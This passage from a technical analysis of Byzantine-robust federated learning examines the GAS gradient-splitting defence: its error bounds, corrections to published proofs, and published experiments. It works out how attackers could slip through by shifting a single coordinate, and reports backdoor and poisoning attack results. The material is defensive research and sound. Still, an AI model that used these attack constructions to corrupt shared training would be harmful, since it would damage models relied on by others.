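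The measured effect of p doesn't follow the bound either. In those experiments the server drew five clients per round. If one of them is an attacker, raising the number of blocks above 100 can reduce the second factor by at most 5%. But accuracy with Multi-Krum rose from 55.1% at 100 blocks to 63.9% at 10,000, then fell to 57.7% with one coordinate per block. These changes can't refute an upper bound, but the bound evidently leaves out whatever caused them.

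### A bound without assumptions about randomness

A cruder argument, derived for this report, avoids all of these problems. It assumes only that the base rule has a known κ and that the server rejects exactly f clients.

For every attacker the server accepts, it rejects an honest client with an equal or higher score. Since a score lies between the Euclidean distance from the reference and √p times that distance, the attacker can be at most √p times as far from the reference as the honest client it displaced. The reference itself is at a limited distance from the honest average, because κ limits its error. Adding up at most f such pairs shows that GAS has a coefficient κ of its own. With φ = f/(n − f), it satisfies

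κ of GAS ≤ (1 + √p)² · (√φ + φ√κ)²

This bound holds for any partition, data and attack, and it is zero when f = 0. However, it gets worse as the number of blocks increases.

The following example shows that this growth can occur. Of 40 honest clients, 30 send zero and the other ten all send the same vector of length 1, spread evenly over the p blocks. Each of these ten scores p · (1/√p) = √p. Ten attackers put their whole deviation into one block, in the direction opposite to the honest ten, with a length just under √p. The coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, so each attacker scores just under √p, and the server accepts the attackers and rejects the honest ten. The squared error is (p + 3)/3 times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. For p = 1, this is the example that Bareilles and colleagues used for their lower bound on Multi-Krum. Attackers who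 change only one coordinate can do this without knowing the partition.

The table gives the range in which the smallest valid κ must lie, with the coordinate-wise median as base rule:

| Method | n = 50, f = 10 | n = 1,000, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 1 to 7.1 | 1 to 4.1 |
| GAS, one block | 1.3 to 5.4 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| GAS, 1,000 blocks | 334 to 1,449 | 10 to 16 |

When few clients are attackers, GAS with one block has a much better guarantee than the median. Its κ is of order f/n, the best order any rule can achieve. This advantage comes entirely from averaging the n − f gradients closest to a robust reference, and splitting gradients into blocks only hurts in the worst case. Splitting can still help against attacks such as LIE, which are far from this worst case because they spread their deviation over all coordinates.

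### What concatenation preserves

Allouah and colleagues proved that if a rule treats each coordinate separately and has coefficient κ in every coordinate, it has the same κ on the whole vector. The same reasoning extends to blocks of any size. Squared Euclidean distances add up across blocks, so

‖update − honest average‖² = sum over blocks of (squared error in the block)
≤ κ · sum over blocks of (average squared distance of honest gradients in the block)
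= κ · (average squared distance of honest gradients on the whole vector)

Layerwise Krum therefore has at most the κ of Krum, and Krum on 1,000 random blocks does too.

Splitting the gradient into blocks does not lower the worst-case κ either. If all clients' gradients agree outside one block, all of the error is in that block. The lower bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum use examples whose gradients lie on a single line, so these examples fit into any block.

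However, concatenation gives a separate guarantee for each block. If every coordinate has the same noise σ, Krum's κ of 7.77 allows a total error of about 4,400σ on the AlexNet gradient, and all of it may fall on one parameter. With 1,000 blocks, the error in any one block is at most about 140σ.

The convergence theorems of Allouah and colleagues apply to the concatenated rule without further work. If clients send exact gradients, training reaches a point where

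‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℒ(w⁰) − ℒ*)/T

Here ℒ is the honest clients' average loss, ℒ* is its lowest possible value, and G² limits only the average squared difference between honest clients. When gradients are noisy, clients can send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. The error from the noise then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, leaving only a multiple of κG². The bound for GAS, which does not use this kind of momentum, still includes V however long training lasts.

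The coefficient λ is less convenient, because the largest distance may belong to a different pair of clients in each block. For example, if the four honest gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each coordinate is a block, the largest distance is 2 both in each block and on the whole vector. If the base rule has an error of 2λ in each block, the total error is √8 · λ, which is √2 times the bound of 2λ for the whole vector.

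In general, concatenation can increase λ by a factor of at most √p. This factor is also at most √(n − f − 1), or 6.2 for 40 honest clients, because one block's largest distance accounts for much of the honest clients' total spread. The values that Farhadkhani and colleagues derived for coordinate-wise rules contain a similar factor, the smaller of √d and 2√(n − f). The increase doesn't occur for rules with a known κ, since λ = √(κ/2) holds for every partition. It doesn't affect GAS either, because GAS uses each reference only within its own block.

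### Does cutting by layer improve Krum's angle?

García-Márquez and colleagues claim more than preservation. They use the older criterion of Blanchard and colleagues, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution with mean g. A rule with output F satisfies it if two conditions hold:

- The expected output points roughly the right way: ⟨𝔼F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.
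- The second, third and fourth moments of ‖F‖ are limited by those of honest gradients.

A smaller α is better. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proved that

sin α = η · √d · σ / ‖g‖

provided that this is less than 1, where η depends only on n and f. García-Márquez and colleagues show that a layerwise rule satisfies the first condition with the largest α of any layer. They then argue that, since sin α is proportional to the square root of the dimension and every layer has fewer dimensions than the whole network, cutting by layer can improve the bound.

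This overlooks the ‖g‖ in the denominator, which also shrinks. A layer with 1% of the coordinates has a tenth of the √d, but if its coordinates are typical, its part of the gradient is also only a tenth as long, and sin α stays the same. When layers differ, the largest layer bound is worse than the bound for the whole gradient, as this invented example shows:

| | η² × total noise variance | Squared length of g | sin α |
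|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2 | 16 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Whole gradient | 17 | 125 | 0.37 |

Both columns add up across layers, so the squared sine for the whole gradient is an average of the layers' squared sines, weighted by the squared length of g in each layer. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the largest layer bound is never below the whole-gradient bound. The two are equal only if all layers have the same ratio of noise to gradient.

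A different calculation, also not in the paper, supports part of the claim. Inner products also add up across layers, so if every layer meets Krum's condition, the layerwise rule satisfies the first condition with the weighted average of the layers' sines in place of their maximum. In the example, this average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24, which is better than the whole gradient's 0.37. An average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares, so this bound is never worse than the one for the whole gradient. The improvement is largest when some layers are much noisier than others.

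Requiring every layer to meet Krum's condition is demanding, because a layer with a small true gradient will often fail it even if the whole gradient meets it. The overall guarantee still holds when a layer fails. Krum's proof first shows that the expected output is within η√d · σ of g, whether or not the condition is met. The squares of the layers' bounds add up to the square of the bound for the whole gradient, so layerwise Krum always keeps at least the original angle bound.

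The proof by García-Márquez and colleagues also needs a small correction in the second condition. They bound the third and fourth powers of ‖F‖ by the sum of the same powers over the layers. This bound can fail. If two layers each have an output of length 1, the whole output has length √2, so its fourth power is 4, while the layers' fourth powers sum to 2. Multiplying the bound by √k for the third power and by k for the fourth, where k is the number of layers, fixes this without affecting the conclusion.

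Their extension to cosine distance has a more serious gap because it assumes gradients of equal length, which clipping to the median does not produce. Even if it did, gradients of equal total length can differ greatly in length within a layer, where the method compares them. The resilience of the full method, Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, therefore remains unproved, and the resilience criterion covers only IID data.

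## How much did gradient splitting help in experiments?

Adding GAS to an existing rule raised accuracy in 143 of the 144 comparisons that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. The gains ranged from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 80 points, depending mostly on how badly the rule did alone. In a 2025 test by another group, GAS helped against some standard attacks, but against others it did worse than the rules it was meant to improve.

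### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), ImageNet-12 (a small subset of the ImageNet photographs) and FEMNIST. On each, they tested six base rules against six attacks, with 20% of clients Byzantine and non-IID data. The server drew about 18 clients per round on FEMNIST and five of 50 on the other datasets. Each figure is the average over five runs of the highest test accuracy a run reached at any point in training. These are some of the most telling cases, in per cent:

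| Dataset and attack | Base rule | Rule alone | With GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LIE | Multi-Krum | 37.0 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LIE | DnC | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10, IPM | DnC | 60.0 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | RBTM | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| FEMNIST, bit flip | DnC | 8.9 | 84.7 |
| FEMNIST, bit flip | Geometric median | 5.5 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-12, label flip | DnC | 5.6 | 63.0 |

Averaged over all attacks and datasets, GAS added 29 points to the geometric median, 22 to Multi-Krum, 12 to Bulyan, 11 each to DnC and the coordinate-wise median, and 4 to RBTM, the relative of the trimmed mean.

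An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the worst result matters more than the average. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), which tests other methods, takes the best accuracy in training under each of nine attacks and reports the lowest of the nine. By the same measure, GAS improved the result by 0.7 to 66 points in all 24 combinations of dataset and base rule that Liu and colleagues tested.

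Three cases raise the average for DnC. Plain DnC collapsed under bit flip and Min-Max on FEMNIST and under label flip on ImageNet-12, and GAS prevented the collapse each time. In the other 21 cases, GAS added only 3 points on average. On CIFAR-10, the differences were about as small as the variation between runs, including in the only case where GAS did worse, under IPM. Liu and colleagues suggest that DnC already estimates the gradient well on small, simple datasets. DnC may also have less to gain from shorter vectors because it already samples coordinates at random, 10,000 of them in these experiments.

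On both CIFAR datasets, plain DnC had a higher average accuracy than GAS with any of the other five base rules. In these experiments, the main benefit of adding GAS to DnC was protection against an occasional collapse in accuracy.

The largest gains from splitting may have little to do with attacks. On FEMNIST, the plain geometric median scored exactly 5.46% under five of the six attacks, which suggests the model gave the same answer for every image. On the same dataset, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, combined the geometric median with nearest-neighbour mixing and reached 83.8% under label flip, with six of 20 clients Byzantine. They used a tenth of Liu and colleagues' learning rate, so the training settings could have caused the low scores. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy without an attack, which would help to settle this, or the accuracy of plain averaging under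 attack.

GAS also had an advantage unrelated to catching attackers. The server was given the number of Byzantine clients among those it drew. When it drew five of 50 clients, 31% of rounds had no attacker, and in those rounds GAS averaged all five gradients, while the coordinate-wise median still used only the middle value in each coordinate. With non-IID data, this difference alone should improve GAS's accuracy relative to the median's.

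### Compared with bucketing

Liu and colleagues also compared GAS with bucketing, which first averages random groups of clients. On CIFAR-10, GAS did better in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was the median under LIE, with 46.6% for GAS and 47.1% for bucketing. The averages over the six attacks, in per cent, show how much of the improvement bucketing achieved:

| Base rule | Alone | With bucketing | With GAS |
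|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 37.2 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| Bulyan | 41.5 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 39.9 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Geometric median | 31.7 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| DnC | 59.1 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| RBTM | 52.8 | 53.6 | 55.4 |

For Bulyan and both medians, bucketing achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that GAS did, even though bucketing does not address the length of the gradients. This suggests that these three rules fell short mostly because they coped poorly with differences between honest clients. Multi-Krum provides the clearest evidence for GAS, which improved it almost twice as much as bucketing did.

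The choice of base rule also mattered much less with GAS. Without GAS, the rules were up to 27 points apart, but with it they were all within 5 points of each other.

Drawing only five clients per round probably put bucketing at a disadvantage. Bucketing in groups of two turns five gradients into three inputs, one of which comes from a single client. In the 21% of rounds with two attackers, the attackers usually land in different groups and corrupt two of the three inputs. A majority of bad inputs would be rarer if more clients were drawn per round. Liu and colleagues suggest combining GAS with bucketing but did not test this.

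### The number of blocks

Liu and colleagues varied the number of blocks p under the LIE attack on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum's accuracy was highest at 10,000 blocks (63.9%) but nearly as high at 1,000 (63.2%). Bulyan did better with shorter blocks, and its accuracy rose from 50.3% at 100 blocks to 59.8% at 10,000, then changed by less than a point. Using more than 10,000 blocks therefore brought little or no improvement with either rule.

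These figures don't match the main results, which were 55.7% with Multi-Krum and 48.9% with Bulyan for the same attack and dataset. Liu and colleagues don't say how many blocks they used in the main experiments. Their published code defaults to 1,000 blocks, which gave 63.2% and 57.1% in the test of p. The main results are closer to the 55.1% and 50.3% measured at 100 blocks.

If the main experiments did use too few blocks, they understate GAS's accuracy against LIE by 8 to 12 points. However, the best p in this test is the one that gave the highest test accuracy under a known attack. A real server would have to choose p without knowing the attack, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the same value works best against the other five attacks.

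### More uneven data and more attackers

More uneven data made GAS less accurate. With the median as base rule, its accuracy under LIE fell from 53.3% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.7 to 46.6% at 0.5 and 41.0% at 0.3. Liu and colleagues write that GAS improves the base rules more when the data are more uneven, but this was true for only some of the rules. As the parameter fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the gain in accuracy from GAS rose from 25 to 41 points for Multi-Krum and from 7 to 15 for Bulyan. It fell from 19 to 15 points for the median and from 35 to 29 for the geometric median, and it stayed below half a point for DnC.

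The number of attackers had a larger effect. The table gives accuracy under LIE on CIFAR-10 in per cent, first for the rule alone and then with GAS:

| Base rule | 5 of 50 Byzantine | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 41.7 / 61.2 | 37.0 / 55.7 | 10.0 / 34.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 46.9 / 57.7 | 28.8 / 46.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 |
| Geometric median | 22.4 / 58.1 | 15.4 / 52.7 | 16.2 / 40.4 |
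| RBTM | 55.9 / 59.7 | 47.7 / 52.1 | 34.9 / 35.8 |
| DnC | 62.3 / 63.1 | 61.1 / 61.9 | 57.3 / 60.1 |

With 15 attackers, plain Multi-Krum did no better than guessing among ten classes. GAS raised its accuracy to 34.7%, a large improvement but still poor. The Byzantine majority among the five clients in about 15% of rounds can't fully explain this, because DnC lost only a few points with the same odds. With this many attackers, choosing DnC helped far more than adding GAS to another rule.

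Increasing the total number of clients to 75 or 100, with a fifth still Byzantine, changed little. GAS with Multi-Krum scored 54.9% and 56.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a server that doesn't know f and rejects a fixed share of the clients it draws. The true share of attackers was 20%. Rejecting 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average over the six base rules, and rejecting 30% lowered it by 2.8. Rejecting too many clients was worse than rejecting too few for every rule except DnC, which lost 4.9 points at 10% and only 1.4 at 30%. Liu and colleagues state the opposite, that GAS generally does better when it excludes more clients. But they explain this by saying that losing honest gradients hurts more than accepting LIE gradients, which fits the measurements and not their claim.

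This test probably provides little evidence about the effect of underestimating f. Ten per cent of five clients is half a client. If the server had rounded this down to zero, it would have averaged all five gradients, and the base rule would have made no difference. But accuracy varied with the base rule, from 45.7% to 56.9%, so the server presumably rejected one client per round, which is also the average number of attackers in a sample of five.

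### A less favourable test in 2025

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) used GAS as a baseline for their own method, FoundationFL, in which the server adds many copies of one carefully chosen client's gradient before computing a trimmed mean or a median. They tested GAS with the same two base rules on six datasets: four of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA), one of smartphone sensor readings of people's movements (HAR) and one of shopping records (Purchase). A fifth of the clients were malicious, and in the main tests all clients took part in every round.

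Some of the attacks differ from those in the 2023 experiments. In the Gaussian attack, malicious clients send random vectors. The Trim attack, from 2020, targets the trimmed mean and the median and tries to push their output far from what it would otherwise be. The Krum attack tries to make Krum select a false gradient. The table shows the test error in per cent, averaged over the six datasets, so lower is better:

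| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | GAS with trimmed mean | Median | GAS with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| Label flip | 22.5 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| Krum | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| Min-Max | 41.2 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| Min-Sum | 42.2 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 27.2 |
| Trim | 49.2 | 45.7 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| Gaussian | 50.8 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 38.3 |

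Under Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Liu and colleagues had also tested, GAS again reduced the error on average. The improvement was largest on MNIST, where the median's error fell from 19% to 10% under Min-Max and from 23% to 10% under Min-Sum. Under the Trim attack, GAS increased the error in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On CIFAR-10 the error reached 90%, the same as random guessing.

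Without an attack, GAS had an error about 3 points higher than plain averaging. The two methods are identical if the server rejects nobody, so the server evidently rejected some clients even when all were honest. The error rose most on CelebA, from 23% to about 33%. CelebA had only 20 clients, so rejecting even one discards a large share of the data.

The Gaussian results are hard to believe. Each random vector has a variance of 200 per coordinate. For ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, the vector would have a length of about 47,000, far longer than any plausible honest gradient. GAS should give such vectors the highest scores in every round and reject them all. Yet GAS had an error of about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 25% without an attack. The implementation of GAS that Fang and colleagues used may therefore differ from the published method. They say only that they used the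 recommended parameter, but no single value of p was best for both base rules in the 2023 experiments.

This casts some doubt on the other results, but a separate experiment makes the Trim result more credible. In it, the server sampled 300 of 1,000 clients per round. GAS had an error of only 7% under the Gaussian attack, close to its normal 5% to 6%. Under the Trim attack, GAS still raised the error from 27% to 32% with the trimmed mean and from 38% to 47% with the median. Small samples can't explain this failure, because a sample of 300 clients almost never has a Byzantine majority.

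GAS did better when Fang and colleagues gave each client only four of the ten MNIST digits. Under label flip, it reduced the error from 31% to 6% with the trimmed mean and from 32% to 7% with the median. Even under the Trim attack, the errors fell from 42% to 31% and from 58% to 35%, respectively. This fits the idea behind GAS, since a rule that discards many honest values should do worst when clients have very different data. But plain averaging had an error of only 13% under the Trim attack, so using either robust rule increased the error, with or without GAS.

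### Backdoors

Fang and colleagues also measured whether GAS stops backdoors, using three existing attacks. In the Scaling attack, malicious clients train on images with a trigger and enlarge the resulting gradients. The other two were DBA, a distributed backdoor attack, and Neurotoxin, which is designed to make backdoors last. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HAR, the plain trimmed mean and median kept the success rate of all three attacks at 6% or less, compared with between 19% and 92% with GAS.

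On HAR, the Scaling attack succeeded 92% of the time against GAS with the trimmed mean, while the test error was 7%. Plain averaging gave almost the same result, with a 91% success rate and a 5% error. This is probably because GAS averages whole gradients, so any malicious gradient it accepts affects every coordinate in full, while the trimmed mean and the median discard extreme values one coordinate at a time.

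GAS made backdoors worse in only some experiments. On CIFAR-10, the Scaling attack succeeded 96% of the time against both plain rules, and 93% and 89% of the time with GAS. On Purchase, it succeeded at most 3% of the time with or without GAS. The doubts about the implementation apply here too, because enlarged gradients should also get high scores. In the experiment with 1,000 clients, however, the Scaling attack still succeeded 28% of the time against GAS with the trimmed mean and 53% with the median, compared with 1% and 2% without GAS.

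### What these experiments did not test

Liu and colleagues recorded the best accuracy reached during training, which can hide a later collapse. A model that reached 55% in round 60 and ended at 10% would be recorded as 55%. A server without clean test data could not identify which round's model to keep.

Ergisi and colleagues found that final accuracy fluctuated strongly on non-IID CIFAR-10 when malicious clients reversed their gradients and honest clients did not use momentum. With four of 20 clients malicious, Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing averaged 54.4% final accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The experiments did not include GAS, so its final accuracy under these conditions is unknown.

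The strength of the LIE attack was also fixed at 1.5 standard deviations. Ergisi and colleagues instead tried several strengths and used the one that moved the server's output farthest from the honest average. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 with three of ten clients malicious, this attack reduced Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median to 10% accuracy, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. These experiments used no momentum and one local step per round. Shifts weaker than 1.5 standard deviations may also damage GAS more, as the earlier calculation for z = 0.47 suggests.

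All six attacks in the 2023 experiments predate GAS, and none was adapted to it. LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum spread their deviation over all coordinates, the pattern that the GAS score penalises most. An attacker who knows how GAS works would more likely concentrate the deviation in a few coordinates.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested a language model, and ResNet-18 was among the largest networks in both studies. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) describes robust training of a language model with nine clients, but the model has only 38 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An attacker can hide √d standard deviations in one coordinate, which is about 3,300 for ResNet-18 and 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. Splitting should matter more at a billion parameters, but we can't tell from these experiments whether GAS would still work.

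## Can an attacker get through by changing only a few coordinates?

Yes, calculation shows that a GAS server can accept a client that sends an ordinary gradient with one enormous value, and the more blocks the server uses, the larger that value can be. Liu and colleagues did not test such an attack. Özfatura and colleagues attacked GAS with larger changes to selected coordinates, but never changed just one. The single-coordinate results below therefore follow from the definition of the score, not from an experiment.

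### One coordinate

R is the distance between a typical honest gradient and the honest average. If every coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ, then R = σ√d, which is 1,572σ for the AlexNet gradient. If the references equal the honest average and an honest client's deviation is spread evenly over the p blocks, the deviation has length R/√p in each block. The client's score is then √p · R, the highest possible for a deviation of length R.

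An attacker can copy the references in every coordinate but one, which it shifts by x. It then scores x in the block containing that coordinate and zero in all the others. As long as x is less than √p · R, the server ranks this attacker above a typical honest client, even if the attacker doesn't know the partition.

If all f attackers do this and the server accepts them, the update moves by f/(n − f) · √p · R in that coordinate. With n = 50 and f = 10, the limits are:

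| Blocks | Largest shift by one attacker | Shift of the update | The same, in standard deviations of that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0.25R | 393 |
| 100 | 10R | 2.5R | 3,930 |
| 1,000 | 31.6R | 7.9R | 12,430 |
| 10,000 | 100R | 25R | 39,300 |

The first row shows the ordinary dimension problem. Splitting the gradient into blocks is meant to reduce this problem, and it does within a single block. With 1,000 blocks, an honest client is only about 50σ from the reference in each block. A shift of 49,700σ is about a thousand times that distance, so a sound base rule will leave it out of the reference. But the server then adds up the distances across blocks, and the attacker's zero distance in the other 999 blocks offsets the large distance in this one.

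A shift of this size can matter a lot. If the noise in a coordinate is 0.0001, the update changes that parameter by about 1.2 in one round, and the attackers can repeat this in the next round.

An attacker can also spread the shift over several coordinates. With 1,000 blocks, an attacker can move 100 randomly chosen coordinates by about 0.33R each, compared with 0.1R if the server doesn't split the gradient. This advantage shrinks as the number of changed coordinates approaches the number of blocks. At 1,000 coordinates, splitting makes the possible shift only about 1.3 times as large.

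The calculation assumes that attackers can match the references. This is easy when the references come from the coordinate-wise median and the attackers can see the honest gradients. If they send ten identical copies of the honest average, these lie near the middle of the 50 values in each coordinate and usually become the median, in about 98% of coordinates if the noise is Gaussian.

Attackers who can't see the honest gradients have to estimate the average from their own data. If ten attackers hold data as varied as everyone else's, the mean of their genuine gradients is about 0.35R from the honest average. This error occurs in every block and uses up about 35% of the permitted score. The attackers can still move the update by about 5.1R, compared with 7.9R when they can see the honest gradients, so hiding those gradients would not prevent the attack.

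### A small example

This example reverses the roles in the earlier one: an honest client now has the evenly spread deviation, and the attacker has the concentrated one. The coordinate-wise median is again the base rule and is zero in every coordinate:

| Client | Gradient | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 2 | Score, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
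| Honest 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest 4 | (−1.9, −1.9, −1.9, −1.9) | 3.8 | 5.37 | 7.6 |
| Byzantine | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without splitting, the server rejects the attacker and recovers the honest average, (−0.225, −0.225, −0.475, −0.475). With two blocks of two coordinates, it rejects the fourth honest client instead. The update becomes (1.5, 0.25, 0, 0), which is 1.91 away from the honest average.

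### The hybrid sparse attack

The attack by Özfatura and colleagues, published in 2024 and revised in 2026, combines two changes to the honest average:

- **A small shift everywhere.** As in LIE, the attackers move every coordinate slightly. With the number of clients in these tests, the shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. It is hard to notice in one round but adds up over many.
- **A larger shift in a few places.** In about 0.5% of coordinates, the shift is 1.5 standard deviations. The attackers choose these coordinates with a network-pruning method, which identifies the weights a network can least do without. They also include small, sensitive groups of parameters, such as those for batch normalisation.

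In the main tests, 25 clients trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Five clients were malicious. They knew the honest gradients but not the server's aggregation rule. Honest clients sent momentum, and GAS used 1,000 blocks. A second version of the attack applied the larger shift to at most a quarter of the weights in the final layer, which spread these changes more evenly through the network. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

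| Defence | IID, no attack | IID, LIE | IID, hybrid | IID, hybrid, more even | Non-IID, hybrid, more even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 55.8 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Bulyan | 87.6 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.0 | 45.1 | 39.5 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8 | 72.8 | 53.5 | 39.5 | 10.0 |
| Geometric median | 88.2 | 48.7 | 52.8 | 42.7 | 10.0 |
| Centered clipping | 87.4 | 80.7 | 39.6 | 33.9 | 17.6 |
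| GAS with Krum | 87.7 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 59.5 | 10.0 |
| GAS with Bulyan | 87.6 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 52.5 | 9.2 |

On IID data, GAS withstood the attack better than any other rule in the table. On non-IID data, no rule produced a useful model, and GAS did no better than guessing. The IID results for the more even version are uncertain, since accuracy for GAS with Krum had a standard deviation of 18 points over the three runs.

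The results also held on smaller networks. On MNIST, with a network of only 80,000 parameters and 100 blocks, GAS with Bulyan lost about 50 points of accuracy on IID data and failed completely on non-IID data. Attackers who had to estimate the honest gradients from their own data did about as much damage as those who could see them.

However, this attack doesn't exploit the weakness in the single-coordinate calculation. The network has about 700,000 parameters, so the larger shift affects about 3,500 of them, or three or four per block. If noise is equal in all coordinates, the whole false gradient is only 0.27R from the honest average. Almost any distance-based method would score it as unusually good, with or without blocks.

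Most of the extra damage to GAS on IID data came from the choice of coordinates. When the attackers picked the 0.5% of coordinates at random, GAS kept 81.2% accuracy with Krum and 80.2% with Bulyan, about the same as under LIE. Choosing important weights reduced accuracy to around 75%.

With random coordinates, changing more of them did more harm. The distances in this table are calculated for equal noise, while the accuracies are the measured IID results:

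| Share of coordinates with the larger shift | Distance from the honest average | GAS with Krum | GAS with Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.27R | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| 5% | 0.41R | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| 20% | 0.71R | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| 50% | 1.08R | 48.3% | 86.8% |

When the false gradients were farther out than a typical honest one, GAS with Bulyan evidently rejected them and recovered almost all of its accuracy, but GAS with Krum did not. When they were closer in, both versions lost more accuracy as the attackers changed more coordinates.

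Özfatura and colleagues say that spreading the changes over the layers makes the attack stronger because GAS inspects each layer separately. This explanation doesn't fit GAS as Liu and colleagues published it, since each random block contains coordinates from many layers. A more convincing explanation, also from the attack paper, is that weights in the final layer vary more between clients, so large changes there add more to the distance.

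The hybrid attack has to keep its changes small in every coordinate because it is also meant to fool the median and the trimmed mean. GAS does not limit individual coordinates, so an attacker who targeted it specifically would have no reason to stop at 1.5 standard deviations. These experiments therefore probably understate what a few changed coordinates could do to GAS.

### When attackers outnumber honest clients in a block

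In an ordinary neural network, every client sends a value for every coordinate, so if most clients are honest, most values in each block are honest too. This doesn't follow when some parameters concern only a few clients.

Recommendation systems are an example. They store an embedding for each item, a short list of numbers that describes a film or a game, and a client computes a useful gradient only for the items its user has interacted with. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that aggregate the gradients for each item's embedding separately, using only the clients that sent one, so each item is a block with its own set of clients.

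Malicious clients can claim to have used any item. If an item has h honest senders and all f malicious clients send the same false gradient for it, the median returns their value whenever f is greater than h, because they are the majority. One of the datasets covers 3,753 users of the games platform Steam, and 97% of the items in it have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of all clients are malicious, there are 197 of them, enough to outnumber the honest senders on nearly all of these items.

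Zhang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew the honest gradients and sent gradients in the opposite direction for every item. They measured how often an item the user had really chosen appeared in the top ten when the system ranked it against 100 random others. The table shows how far this hit rate fell compared with the same rule without an attack, first with 1% malicious clients and then with 3%:

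| | Steam | ML100K (films) | ML1M (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interactions per item | 22 | 59 | 270 |
| Number of attackers | 37 / 116 | 9 / 29 | 61 / 186 |
| Median | −54% / −84% | −9% / −29% | −5% / −82% |
| Trimmed mean | −64% / −90% | −14% / −70% | −10% / −82% |
| Krum | −55% / −85% | 0% / −85% | −4% / −79% |
| Clipping by length | −81% / −81% | −18% / −45% | −2% / −5% |

On Steam, 1% of clients is 37 attackers, which is more than the honest users of an average item, and the damage is severe. On ML1M, 1% did little harm, but at 3% the median, the trimmed mean and Krum failed. Clipping, which limits each client's influence and does not depend on finding a majority, held up much better at 3% on ML1M, but not on Steam.

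Weaker attackers also succeeded. When each malicious client could send gradients for no more items than the most active honest user did, 3% malicious clients reduced the hit rate under median aggregation by 88% on Steam, but by 21% on ML1M. Attackers who couldn't see the honest gradients all sent the same random noise. On ML100K, this had little effect on the hit rate under the median when 5% of clients were malicious, but reduced it by 94% when 10% were.

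The server could treat a missing gradient as zero. This restores the honest majority, but the median is zero for every item that fewer than half the clients use, so the system never learns about most items. The server could instead ignore an item until more than 2f clients have sent gradients for it, which guarantees an honest majority among them. With 197 attackers on Steam, that would exclude almost the whole catalogue.

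Zhang and colleagues did not test GAS. Its random blocks would mix coordinates from many items, and the server would score clients on their whole gradients, so attackers could not succeed just by outnumbering honest clients on one item. But an attacker could behave normally on popular items and deviate as far as the score allows on a rare one, where few honest gradients would counteract the change. Word embeddings in language models have a similar weakness, because each client's text contains only part of the vocabulary.

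### Possible remedies

If the server caps the length of every gradient at that of a typical honest one, a single changed coordinate can't be larger than that length. When noise makes up most of an honest gradient, the cap reduces the largest shift an attacker can cause from √p · R to about R, the same as without splitting the gradient into blocks.

The hybrid attack works without gradients with large norms, so capping the norm does little against it. Centered clipping, which applies a similar cap, reached only 33.9% accuracy on IID data under the more even version of the attack.

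Shortening gradients before scoring them can also help attackers avoid detection. When Özfatura and colleagues applied centered clipping before Multi-Krum on non-IID data, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% under Min-Max and from 50% to 36% under LIE, though it rose by 8 to 11 points under Min-Sum and the hybrid attack. A GAS server would probably do better to score the original gradients before shortening the ones it accepts.

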